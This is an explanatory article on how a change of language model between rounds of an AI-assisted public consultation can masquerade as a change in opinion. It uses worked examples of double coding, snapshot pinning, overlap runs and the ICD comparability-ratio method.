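# Comparing repeated AI-assisted consultations when the model has changed between rounds

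## Why a change of model can look like a change of opinion

In a public consultation, a government, company or civic organisation asks people for their views before it makes a decision. In an AI-assisted consultation, a language model (a program that takes in and produces text) does part of the work. It may interview participants, sort their answers by subject, or write the summary that decision-makers read. Some organisers later hold another round and compare the results. By then the model has usually changed, because its maker has updated or withdrawn it or the organisers have switched to a better or cheaper one. If the results differ, the public may have changed its mind, the new model may have handled the answers differently, or both may have happened.

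Organisers turn to language models mainly because consultations produce more writing than officials can read. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* mentions a backlog of unexamined public comments at California's Environmental Protection Agency. But the uses go well beyond reading. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, the OECD sorted 50 cases from 22 countries into nine kinds of use, including translation, moderation, live facilitation and "sense-making", the analysis of large amounts of text.

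Opinion pollsters try to reach people who together resemble the population, and mostly offer them fixed answers, which can be counted without interpretation. Carnegie California (2025), the Californian programme of a foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 1,601 adult residents about AI this way. In a consultation, by contrast, participants often choose to sign up, and much of what they contribute is free text. Before anyone can count free-text answers, a person or a model has to decide what each one is about, a step researchers call coding. The coder works from a list of themes, which are categories of opinion or reason, and may assign several to one answer. The list, together with the definitions and rules for applying it, is the codebook.

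A round is one run of a consultation, from asking the questions to publishing the result. The pipeline is all the models, prompts, settings and human checks that turn what people wrote into what the organiser publishes.

### Consultations that come back

Engaged California, a programme managed by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, has held three exercises since early 2025. The first dealt with recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. People affected by the fires opted in and rated the importance of ten topics on a five-point scale (Engaged California, *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*). They also wrote 1,289 comments, which experts used generative AI to help reduce to 19 policy options for residents to vote on (Engaged California, *LA aligns on recovery plans*). In autumn 2025 the programme asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left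 2,477 comments over ten weeks.

The third exercise, on AI and work, opened on 7 May 2026. Any resident could sign up for the first phase, but the live discussions that followed were limited to a smaller group selected to reflect the state's workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part across the surveys and discussions. The state announced the report on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely.

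Fire survivors, civil servants and the general public answered different questions, so nobody can read a trend across these three exercises. They form a series in that one office keeps using and improving the same method. A contributor's article in the Los Angeles Times, *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), describes it as a strength that each engagement refines the methodology, and the office's director told Government Technology that he values being able to change tools that do not work. This is sensible for a young programme, but it will cause problems when California asks about AI again and somebody compares the new leading themes with those of 2026.

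For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of a set of prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should behave. A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI warned that the ranking depends on which model does it, and recommended that future research test how much results vary between models.

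OpenAI described this work as a first iteration, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. Suppose OpenAI repeats the exercise with a newer ranker and reports agreement of 85%. The extra five points could come from the participants, the ranker, or the Model Spec, which OpenAI set out to revise in response to what the participants had told it. Other organisations already work in repeated rounds, including the Collective Intelligence Project with its Global Dialogues on AI.

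Smaller bodies face the same difficulty with fewer staff. Weinberg (2026) reports in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long answers on a contested land-use question. In London, LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* presents a tool for analysing consultation answers that works with several models and lets the user either supply a list of topics or have the model generate one. A council officer using such a tool may need only a few seconds to change the model.

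### What the 12 points could mean

Suppose a town wants to close some of its central streets to cars. The council asks residents what they think of the plan and receives 2,000 written answers. Model A codes the answers and assigns the theme "safety" to 600 of them, or 30%. A year later the council asks again and receives another 2,000 answers. By then model B has replaced model A, and it assigns "safety" to 840 answers, or 42%. The rise of 12 percentage points could reflect growing concern about safety, a difference in how the two models code answers, or both.

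Opinion may have changed, but a change of model could also produce the rise. For example, the answer "My daughter could cycle to school on her own" mentions neither danger nor safety. One model may file it only under "children" and "cycling", while another adds "safety". A codebook that defines the theme only as "mentions safety" gives no ground for calling either model wrong. If the second batch of answers were exactly like the first, model A would leave 1,400 of them without the theme. Model B would need to add it to only 240 of those, about one in six, to produce the whole rise.

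*How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation, describes how a model labelled employees' comments using 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but occasionally the model could not place a comment and attached all 65. Staff noticed, wrote fuller definitions into the prompt and labelled the remaining odd cases by hand. Had they missed, say, 50 such comments out of 2,477, every subtheme in the report could have gained up to two percentage points. If a later model did not make this error, interest in every subject would then have appeared to fall at once.

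The possible sources of a difference between rounds add up as follows:

observed change = real change + model effect + other differences

The observed change, which the town can see, is 12 percentage points (42% minus 30%). Real change is the change in what people think between rounds. The model effect is the difference in results from using one model rather than another in the same round. Here, it is the gap between model B's 42% and the share that model A would have found in the same 2,000 answers. Other differences include who took part, how the council worded the question, and what was in the news that month. They also include a rewritten prompt or an amended codebook, since either can change the result even when the model stays the same.

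The town knows two of the numbers it needs but not a third. Leaving aside the other differences for now, the table shows four possible values for the missing number, all consistent with the information the council has.

| What happened | Model A, round one | Model A, round two (never run) | Model B, round two | Change in the answers | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people wrote about safety | 30% | 42% | 42% | +12 | 0 |
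| Some of each | 30% | 36% | 42% | +6 | +6 |
| The answers stayed as they were | 30% | 30% | 42% | 0 | +12 |
| Fewer people wrote about safety | 30% | 25% | 42% | −5 | +17 |

In the last row, the published trend is in the wrong direction. A flat result can also hide a real change, because a real rise of 12 points and a model effect of minus 12 would leave the town with 30% in both rounds and no reason to look further. The table also uses model A to compare the rounds, which works only if model A misses the theme, or assigns it wrongly, about as often in one round as in the other. Checking that takes human coders.

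More participants would not reduce the model effect. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance in who is drawn. With 2,000 randomly drawn answers in each round, the 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way at the 95% level; with 20,000 in each round, the margin would be less than 1 point. (Strictly, even the 3-point margin does not apply to the town, because its participants chose themselves.) But if model B adds "safety" to nine answers in every hundred that model A would have left without it, it does so 180 times in 2,000 answers and 1,800 times in 20,000. A larger consultation would produce the same wrong figure with a narrower margin, making it look more reliable.

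Closed questions partly avoid this problem because no model has to interpret the answers, as with the five-point ratings in the wildfire exercise. If the town had asked residents in both rounds to rate how much safety mattered to them, a change of coding model could not have caused a rise in that rating, though a change in who answered could have. But ratings cover only the subjects the organiser thought of beforehand, and organisers ask for free text largely to hear about other subjects.

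### What respondents wrote and what the public thinks

"Real change" can mean a change in what respondents wrote or a change in what the wider public thinks. A town should decide which one it is looking for before it starts checking.

If the cycling club emailed its members a week before the second round and many of them responded, more answers would mention safety. The rise would be real, and any competent coder would find it, but it may not reflect a change of opinion among the town's residents. Perhaps nobody changed their mind and a different set of people wrote in. A new sentence on the form asking about "safe streets" could have the same result. A serious accident shortly before the round is harder to classify, because it may change opinion for years or only make people think about safety for a fortnight.

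A council that only wants to compare what its respondents wrote therefore has to remove the effects of the model change and any other change in the pipeline. A council that wants to draw conclusions about its residents must also account for turnout, wording and events, which work on the models cannot do. Turnout changes easily. Engaged California's director told Government Technology that its results depend on how well the state spreads the word. For the AI exercise, his office had the platform ready on the day of the announcement, after delays in both earlier pilots, in the hope of drawing more people in. Some responses may also not come from people. Weinberg describes at least 20,000 AI-generated comments sent to Southern California's main air-pollution authority during a decision on gas appliances. Even if two models coded such comments identically, the count would not measure public opinion.

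### What the town can run again

A council may not know that its model has changed. Providers often sell a model under a general name, or alias, and can change the version it refers to. If the town's contract names only "Reader", the provider may swap the underlying model between rounds without the town choosing it. If the contract instead names a snapshot, which is one fixed, dated version such as "Reader, version of 3 March", the town can use the same model again for as long as the provider keeps it available.

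The model's role determines whether the town can still measure a model effect after the event. In a processing role, the model works on answers people have already given, as when it codes the 2,000 letters about street closures. In a participant-facing role, people see the model's output before they answer or vote, as when a chatbot interviews residents about the closures and bases its next question on their last reply. Anthropic Interviewer, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, conducts interviews of this kind.

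The OECD draws a similar line between the "front office" of government, which deals with the public, and the "back office". Its typology places sense-making in both, so the same kind of tool can play either role. In the wildfire exercise, AI identified themes in residents' comments. Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery* charts the comments by theme and offers the full set for download. The grouping can be treated as processing, because anyone can code that file again with another model. It was also part of the consultation for any resident who studied the charts before taking part, and the programme designed them partly to help people prepare for the coming discussions. The 19 policy options were participant-facing from the start. A different model might have helped to produce a different list, and nobody can know how residents would have voted on it. OpenAI's participants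 likewise ranked replies that models had written.

An organiser can reprocess stored answers with a new model but cannot repeat a conversation. If a town has kept the 2,000 letters from its first round, it can have the new model code them at any time and compare the results with the original codes letter by letter. If a chatbot interviewed those 2,000 residents instead, the town has only the transcripts. The new model can code these too, but the replies in them are answers to the old chatbot's questions, and interviewing the residents again would not repeat the first round because they have already heard those questions. To learn what a different interviewer would have drawn out, the council has to use both interviewers in the same round and assign residents to them at random.

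## Recording what the model does and keeping the old version available

Before the council can rerun anything, it needs an inventory of where in its pipeline a model acted and which model it was. Staff will remember the chatbot but may forget that the web form translated Polish answers into English before anyone read them. The inventory below is for a town that uses a model wherever it can.

| Task | What the model does in the town's consultation | Can the town repeat it afterwards? |
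|---|---|---|
| Translation | Turns Polish answers into English | Yes, if it kept the Polish |
| Interviewing | Asks residents follow-up questions about the closures | No |
| Drafting | Writes the street plans on which residents vote | It can draft new plans but cannot repeat the vote |
| Theme generation | Proposes a list of themes from the answers | Yes |
| Coding | Assigns themes to each answer | Yes |
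| Summarising | Writes the two pages that councillors read | Yes |
| Scoring | Rates how much evidence each answer contains | Yes |

Participants also see the model's output if it translates the questionnaire. Polish speakers, for example, answer the questions as the model phrased them. Spam filters belong in the inventory too, because the answers they remove never reach the coder.

### How an early stage changes a later one

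A single row of the table may involve a chain of requests to a model. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, builds a tool called Consult that helps civil servants analyse consultation answers. In DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record of 14 May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets out six tasks:

1. Question expansion adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own.
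2. Sentiment analysis labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. Topic generation lists the themes in each batch of answers. The labels from sentiment analysis determine which answers share a batch.
4. Topic condensation merges similar themes from different batches.
5. Topic refinement rewords the themes in neutral terms.
6. Topic mapping returns to the individual answers and assigns themes to each.

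The public never interacts with Consult, so all six of its tasks are processing roles. But a department cannot treat them as six separate checks, because each task works on what the previous ones produced.

Suppose a resident of the town writes, "Fewer cars, yes, but how does the ambulance get to my mother?" The old model labels this as disagreement. The letter goes into a batch of objections where nine others mention ambulances or fire engines, and the model lists "emergency access" as a theme. The new model labels the same ten letters as agreement, so they are spread across several batches of supporters' letters, where one mention among 50 letters is easy to miss. If "emergency access" is not on the list of themes, the mapping stage cannot assign it to any letter, even one that is only about emergency access. The town would then report the concern in the first year but not in the second,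 though residents had written the same things.

In the Incubator's own test, the model's agree-or-disagree labels matched a senior policy adviser's about 85% of the time. Two models with 85% accuracy could still disagree with each other on up to 30% of answers if they made their mistakes on different ones. In the town, up to 600 of the 2,000 letters could then receive a different label even though both models were equally accurate.

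Merging themes can also change the headline figure. Suppose that 400 of 2,000 letters mention traffic danger and 350 mention safe cycling, including 150 that mention both. If the model merges the two themes into "safety", the new theme covers 600 letters, or 30%, whereas the larger of the two separate themes covers only 20%.

The software around the model changes too. The Incubator publishes Consult's AI stages as a free package called ThemeFinder. The code in the package's *API reference* had no sentiment stage by March 2026. By default it takes answers in file order, 50 at a time, so if a campaign group's letters all arrive on one day, they will probably share a batch. A town that updated the package between rounds could get different themes from the same model. The council needs to record this difference separately from the model effect, under "other differences" in the sum from the previous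 section.

Even with the same model snapshot, an unchanged pipeline may produce two different lists of themes from the same letters. ThemeFinder condenses up to 75 themes at a time. While more than 30 remain, it shuffles the list between passes without a fixed seed, the starting number that would make the shuffle repeatable. If the town's 40 batches yielded ten themes each, the first pass would handle 400 themes in six groups, and chance would influence which of the merged themes were grouped together in the next pass.

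### What to store

Missing material can make even published work hard to repeat. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Of 18 that seemed to supply complete code and data, 13 could not be run. The team ran the other five and partly reproduced two, but fully reproduced none. Incomplete material stopped more of these attempts than model changes did. The original researchers had published their material for others to use, whereas a council that keeps only its final report will have much less material when it repeats a consultation.

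For each round, the town should keep:

- The answers as residents submitted them, in the original language, each with its own number. The Polish word *bezpieczeństwo* can mean "safety" or "security". If this year's translation has "security", the coding model may file the answer under crime, and only the Polish text will reveal the reason.
- The snapshot behind each task, the company that supplied it and the dates of the run.
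- The full prompts, and the version number of any software that contains them.
- The settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, as well as the batch size, the order of the answers and any seed.
- The codebook as it stood when coding began, with the date of every later amendment.
- What each intermediate stage produced: translations, sentiment labels, the lists of themes before and after merging, and the answers that the model failed to process.
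- The model's codes before anyone corrected them and, in a separate file, the corrected codes.
- The exact wording of what residents agreed to when they handed over their answers.

Standard software may not save every intermediate result. ThemeFinder's find_themes function runs the whole analysis. The version in the *API reference* returns the final themes and the codes but neither of the earlier lists of themes. It also reports which answers failed at the mapping stage but discards its record of failures during theme generation. However, according to *ThemeFinder*, the description that accompanies version 0.8.2 of the package, the function also outputs intermediate results. A council should therefore run a small test to see what its version saves. If the early lists are missing, its staff can call the stages one by one and store each result.

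People's corrections also need to be recorded separately from the model's original output. *Consult Evaluation* (2025) is the Incubator's assessment of the tool on a consultation about disability benefits. The policy team could add, edit or remove themes before the mapping began, and reviewers then corrected the mapping answer by answer. In the main phase, which covered 70,738 answers, they changed 27% of the mappings. They added 19,047 theme assignments and removed 6,498, a net gain of 12,549. If the department had kept only the corrected mappings and later compared them with a new model's uncorrected ones, the new model would seem to assign fewer themes even if it behaved exactly like the old one.

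The department also began generating themes before the consultation closed. Because late answers might raise other matters, the Incubator had a reviewer check 200 answers to each question after closing. Anyone regenerating the themes later needs to know which answers had arrived when the model first produced them, so the town should store that cut-off date as well.

Permission is the one item that the council cannot easily add later. If its privacy notice promises to delete all answers once the report is out, or names one company as the only processor, the council may be unable to give them to another model. Before the first round, the notice should say how long the council will keep the answers and that it may analyse them again with different software, possibly from a different supplier. Such reuse is workable, since the Incubator tested Consult on past consultations that other departments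 shared under written agreements.

### Which GPT-4o?

Consult's transparency record is a good test of these rules because it is detailed and public, and the team also publishes its code. DSIT lists the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the government accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The entry under "model version" is "2024-02-01 - API Version". That date identifies a version of the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, not the model. The entry would fit any of the three GPT-4o snapshots listed in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), which are dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, all later than the date in the record.

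The record also omits the temperature and the version of ThemeFinder. The version matters because the package includes the prompts, so a new release can change the model's instructions. piwheels' *themefinder* (2025), a page on a site that distributes such packages, lists seven releases between 23 January and 10 April 2025. DSIT dates its comparison with human labellers to November 2024, before any of these releases. The accuracy figures in the record may therefore have been produced with different prompts, and perhaps a different GPT-4o, from those in use when DSIT published the record.

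Developers commonly call a model without specifying a snapshot. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches source code for poor practices in using language models. It flagged 72 of 200 open-source systems for calling a model without fixing its version, and when the researchers checked 23 of these warnings by hand, 22 were correct. It also flagged 73 systems for leaving the temperature at its default, which can differ between providers and change over time. An unfixed version tends to recur throughout the code because programmers repeat the same alias wherever they call the model.

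In *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, the Incubator tells its developers to rerun its evaluations whenever they change the pipeline. That rule is right for changes they make themselves, but the snapshot behind an alias can change while the pipeline's code stays the same, and then the rule gives nobody a reason to rerun the evaluations.

Public documents do not show which model Consult uses today. Neither *Consult Evaluation* nor *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the project's official page as of 2 September 2026, names a model. The model is also hard to infer from the code, because ThemeFinder works with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and with several open ones. According to the official page, the Incubator is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider roll-out in 2027. A department that used Consult in 2025 and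 wants to repeat the exercise after that roll-out should ask for the model snapshot behind both runs, starting now, while somebody can still look it up.

### How long a snapshot lasts

A correct record is not enough for the town, because providers retire models, and customers can no longer use them after that date. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this affects medical research. The researchers took 61,077 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and used a model to pick out those that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. (They identify their own model as GPT-4o-2024-08-06 at temperature 0, which is the form that Consult's record needed.) Human reviewers checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96.2% accurate. The researchers then looked up release and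 retirement dates for the 50 most common models.

This left 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers, from 2022 to early 2026. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to do so within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or just under 18 months. In 256 cases, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out. The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic had withdrawn before 57 of the 172 papers that cite it appeared.

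These figures do not apply directly to a council. Researchers use a model months before they publish, so the time from use to retirement is longer than 538 days. However, the 42% leaves out GPT-4o, which has 1,318 mentions, because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for it. The share would grow if OpenAI set one soon.

The retirement dates are more useful for planning. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has scheduled its retirement for December 2026, which is also about 16 months. Some models last much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and is due to retire it on 23 October 2026, although that name has covered more than one version. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 are due to retire the same day, and Google has scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement for 20 October.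 An organiser who coded a round with one of the models retiring in October 2026 and has not yet tested a successor has about two weeks left to compare them.

For a snapshot that lasts 16 months, the number of rounds it can serve depends on its age when the organiser first uses it:

| Age of the snapshot at the first round | Yearly rounds it can code | Two-monthly rounds it can code |
|---|---|---|
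| New | 2 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 7 |
| 6 months | 1 | 5 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |

A yearly consultation can use such a snapshot for two rounds at most, and only if the first takes place within four months of the release. A panel that asks people every two months can use it for more rounds, but must still change models at least once every 16 months.

### When to run both models

To measure the model effect, the organiser needs an overlap run, in which the old and new models process the same answers. After model A is retired, model B can still code the stored first-round letters. But the town can no longer have model A code the second-round letters, and those codes were missing when it first saw its 12-point rise. It also cannot run model A twice on the same letters to learn how much its codes vary by chance, or use it to code a theme that the council added later.

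Suppose the town used "Reader, version of 3 March" for its first round in 2026, and its second round closes on 31 May 2027. If the provider switches off that snapshot after 16 months, on 3 July 2027, the town has from 1 June to 3 July to run the old model on the new answers. If it needs four weeks to do this and check the results, it must start by 5 June. If the second round slips to the autumn, the old model will no longer be available. In that case, the council should run the old model again on the first-round letters before July, run its likely successor on them too, and store everything.

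A panel that runs every two months has more time. It can do the overlap run in the second-to-last round before the old version is retired, which leaves a spare round in case something fails. There is much less time when participants use the model directly, because the comparison has to take place during the round, so the old version must stay available until the round closes.

All this depends on how early the provider announces a model's retirement date. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of retirements, but Wolfrath and colleagues point out that schedules change. Before the first round, the council should find the notice period in its contract and compare it with the time it needs for an overlap run. If the notice period is shorter, the council should negotiate a longer one or do the run as soon as a plausible successor is available. If the council gets the model through a supplier or cloud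 service, it should plan around the notice that it will itself receive. One member of staff should be responsible for reading retirement notices.

### Pin, host or switch

The simplest way to keep rounds comparable is to pin a model snapshot by naming it in both the contract and the code. This takes almost no effort at the start, but users must trust the provider not to change the snapshot. OpenAI has said it will not change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs. Angermeir and colleagues quote this promise and add that nobody has yet shown how far it holds in practice. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that offers exact version choice, lasting access and trustworthy assurances together.

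The town can at least watch for unannounced changes. It sets aside 200 letters and has the pinned model code them several times in one week, to see how much the codes vary when the model hasn't changed. It then repeats the run every month. If far more codes change than did in that first week, something has probably changed on the provider's side. This check costs very little and also works for an alias.

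Pinning may also keep the town on a weaker model. Suppose 800 letters in the second round are about safety, and model A misses one in five of them while model B misses one in twenty. Model A finds 640 and model B finds 760. If the council kept model A to make the rounds comparable, it would miss 120 letters that it could have counted. Those letters may not be a random sample if, for example, the older model misses long letters or clumsy translations more often. While both models are available, the council can take the trend from model A and this year's figures from model B, provided it states which model produced which figures.

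The town could also use a model with open weights, which no provider can retire once the town has its own copy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it for as long as they like. The town should store the files itself, if the licence allows, because a download page can disappear. It should also record the hardware and software it uses, since Michaelov and colleagues warn that both can alter a model's output even when the weights stay the same.

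With open weights, residents' letters can stay on the council's own machines, but someone has to buy or rent those machines and keep them running, and a small town may have no one to do this. Quality may also be a concern, though Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which open models competed with commercial ones on particular tasks, such as summarising medical evidence. The town has to test on its own letters whether open models do equally well at coding letters about street closures. A model that stays fixed for ten years will also fall further behind newer ones each year, so the drawbacks of a weaker model apply here too.

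The remaining choice is to switch to the new model and run both models once. The town gets the better model and an estimate of how much the switch changed its figures. The extra computing takes little time. In the Incubator's test, Consult took three minutes to process a sample that took people six hours. Checking the results takes longer. Reviewers in the disability-benefits evaluation spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, which comes to about ten and a half hours for 2,000 letters. The actual total would be rather higher, because long answers take much longer to check. The town also has to repeat this work at every switch.

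For a yearly consultation that codes stored answers, the best trade-off is usually to pin the newest suitable snapshot and plan an overlap run before the provider retires it. The case for open weights is stronger for a series meant to last many years. An organiser who instead relies on an alias saves a few minutes of work but may never learn when the model changed. None of these choices makes the codes correct, and even a fixed model can make different mistakes when people's writing changes.

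### When no people take part

Some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer survey questions as if it were a member of the public. These simulated participants are an extreme case of the problem. If they are asked the same questions each year and given no new information about real people, none of the change in their answers can reflect a change in real people. Answers from a fixed model should vary only by chance, so any further change after a switch to a new model is an effect of the model.

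Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tested this with three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. They wrote 160 claims like those fact-checkers see and had each version rate how harmful a claim could be to particular groups. The model answered as a man, as a woman or without a stated gender, and the prompts stayed the same throughout.

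Many of the ratings changed. On claims about illegal immigration, the simulated men's average rose by 0.39 points between the first and last versions, while the simulated women's fell by 1.05. In a real survey, that would look as if men's and women's views had shifted by 1.44 points relative to each other within seven months. Ratings of harmless control claims, such as "A circle is round", also moved by between 0.19 and 0.55 points, even though people's views on those claims had not changed.

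GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of these shifts doesn't indicate how much today's models would shift. But a better model would not supply the missing human answers. If the town replaced the real residents in its second round with 2,000 simulated ones, it would learn nothing about whether residents' opinions had changed, even if it kept every prompt and pinned every model snapshot.

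## Coding both rounds with both models

The town's rise from 30% to 42% comes from comparing model A's codes for the first round with model B's codes for the second. To separate the effect of switching models from a change in the letters, the town needs an overlap run of the coding stage, known as double coding. In a full double coding, each model codes all 4,000 letters from both rounds. In this section, "real change" means a change in what respondents wrote, whatever the cause.

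| Share of letters coded "safety" | Round one | Round two | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% (600 letters) | 34% (680 letters) | +4 |
| Model B | 39% (780 letters) | 42% (840 letters) | +3 |
| Model effect (B minus A) | +9 | +8 | |

The council already had the 30% and the 42%. Running model B on the old letters gives the 39%, and running model A on the new letters gives the 34%.

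### Two ways to split 12 points

The council can get from 30% to 42% by changing the round first or the model first:

- Round first: (34 − 30) + (42 − 34) = 4 points of change + 8 points of model effect
- Model first: (39 − 30) + (42 − 39) = 9 points of model effect + 3 points of change

Both sums are correct. They differ by a point because the model effect was 9 points in the first round and 8 in the second. The effect depends on what people write, so it would shrink if fewer residents in the second year wrote letters that only model B codes as safety, such as the one about the daughter cycling to school.

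The models disagree by only one point. On either calculation, the switch of model produced at least two-thirds of the apparent rise, and mentions of safety actually went up by 3 or 4 points. The council should publish that range, because an average of 3.5 would hide the difference between the models. If it needs a single figure for a series that model B will code from now on, it should use model B's 3 points, because next year's result will be compared with model B's 42%.

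A larger disagreement between the models could leave the direction of change unclear. If model B had found the safety theme in 45% of the first-round letters, model A's coding would show a rise of 4 points and model B's a fall of 3. The council could not report a direction until people had read the letters on which the models differed and decided what the theme should cover.

Chance is also a more plausible explanation for the rise once the model effect is removed. Even if the letters were a random sample, a rise of 3 or 4 points would be close to the 3-point margin of error, while a rise of 12 would be far outside it.

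Totals also don't show how often two models disagree. Model B's first-round total is 180 letters higher than model A's. Model B may have added the theme to 180 letters and removed it from none, or added it to 240 and removed it from 60, in which case the models disagree on 300 letters. Even when a theme has the same total under both models, it may cover quite different letters. The council should therefore count additions and removals separately.

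### What has to stay the same

The split works only if nothing but the model differs between the two rows of the table. Both models need the same codebook, prompt and text, in the same order and batches. The council should compare each model's uncorrected codes. Themes that appear in only one round need separate treatment.

Staff may have spent months adjusting the prompt to suit model A, and it may work badly with model B. If they write a new prompt for model B, the differences in the table will reflect both the new model and the new prompt. They can also run model B with the old prompt on one round to find out how much of the effect comes from the new wording.

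A town that changed its translation model at the same time as its coding model has to choose which effect to measure. If both coding models code the stored translations, the table shows the effect of changing the coding model alone. If the old models translate and code the letters and the new models then do the same, the table shows the combined effect of both changes, which is what altered the published figure.

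### Running each model more than once

Because a model's codes can vary by chance, the town should run each model several times on each round.

Suppose model A codes the first-round letters three times and finds safety in 592, 600 and 608 of them. A single run then typically differs from the average by about 8 letters, or 0.4 percentage points. Assume the other three cells of the table vary as much and each figure comes from a single run. Because independent errors partly cancel, the typical chance error in a comparison grows with the square root of the number of figures it uses. The model effect in one round uses two figures, so its typical error is about 11 letters (8 × √2), and an effect of 180 letters is far too big to be chance.

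The gap between the two splits is less certain. The model effect is 180 letters in round one and 160 in round two, so the gap is 20 letters. Because the gap is calculated from all four figures, its typical error is 16 letters (8 × √4), and a gap of 20 could easily be due to chance. Averaging three runs in every cell would cut the error to about 9 letters. That would take 12 runs of 2,000 letters each, and the town has already done two of those runs.

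The town should check individual letters as well as totals, because a total can stay the same even when letters are coded differently. If two runs of model A code 40 letters differently, and models A and B code 300 differently, most of those 300 differences come from the change of model.

How much models vary from run to run depends on the task. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had three models code 5,072 German survey answers with the same codebook, running each model twice at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means identical codes, Mistral NeMo scored 1.00, GPT-4o 0.99 and Llama 3.2 between 0.94 and 0.95. Stable codes can still be wrong. Mistral NeMo was the most consistent model, but it matched the human experts much less closely than GPT-4o did.

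Consistency was lower in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), which used 903 answers from a survey of European PhD students. GPT-5.4's agreement with itself was 0.76, and the figure for the human coders was 0.68, on an index where 1 means two codings grouped the answers identically and 0 means they agreed no better than chance. The coders in this study developed their categories from the answers, which leaves more room for variation than a fixed codebook does. The two studies also used different measures, so the town cannot use either study's figure and has to do its own repeated runs.

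### How health statisticians code the same deaths twice

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. Countries count causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. Each revision can change the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions. Recorded deaths from a disease may then suddenly rise or fall even though people are dying of the same things as before.

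The United States moved from the ninth revision, ICD-9, to the tenth, ICD-10, with the deaths of 1999. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics coded a set of earlier deaths under both. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report the first results, from 1,852,671 deaths in 1996, about 80% of that year's total. The State of Michigan calls the procedure "double-coding" in its own health statistics. For each cause, the Center calculated a comparability ratio:

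comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 50,526 ÷ 72,371, or 0.6982. Pneumonia often results from another illness, and ICD-10 widened the range of illnesses that coders must choose over pneumonia when a death certificate lists both. Many deaths therefore moved from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes.

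Without the ratio, the published figures would have been misleading. The country recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144 and reduces the fall to 0.7%.

The Center also used its new summary list of 113 causes for both codings. The old list had 72 causes and grouped accidents with "adverse effects", while the new one counted accidents separately, so a ratio calculated across the two lists would have reflected the change of list as well as the change of coding rules. To apply the new list to the ICD-9 coding, the statisticians worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged to each cause. The town likewise gives both models one codebook.

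In the town's first round, the ratio of model B's safety figure to model A's is 39 ÷ 30, or 1.30. Multiplying model A's 30% by 1.30 gives 39%, which the council can compare with this year's 42%.

### Why a ratio may not carry over

The death statistics show why it is risky to calculate 1.30 once and apply it to every later round and theme.

The ratio was 0.9858 for heart disease, 1.1949 for septicaemia and 1.5536 for Alzheimer's disease. A council likewise can't infer its ratio for "parking" or "local shops" from its ratio for "safety".

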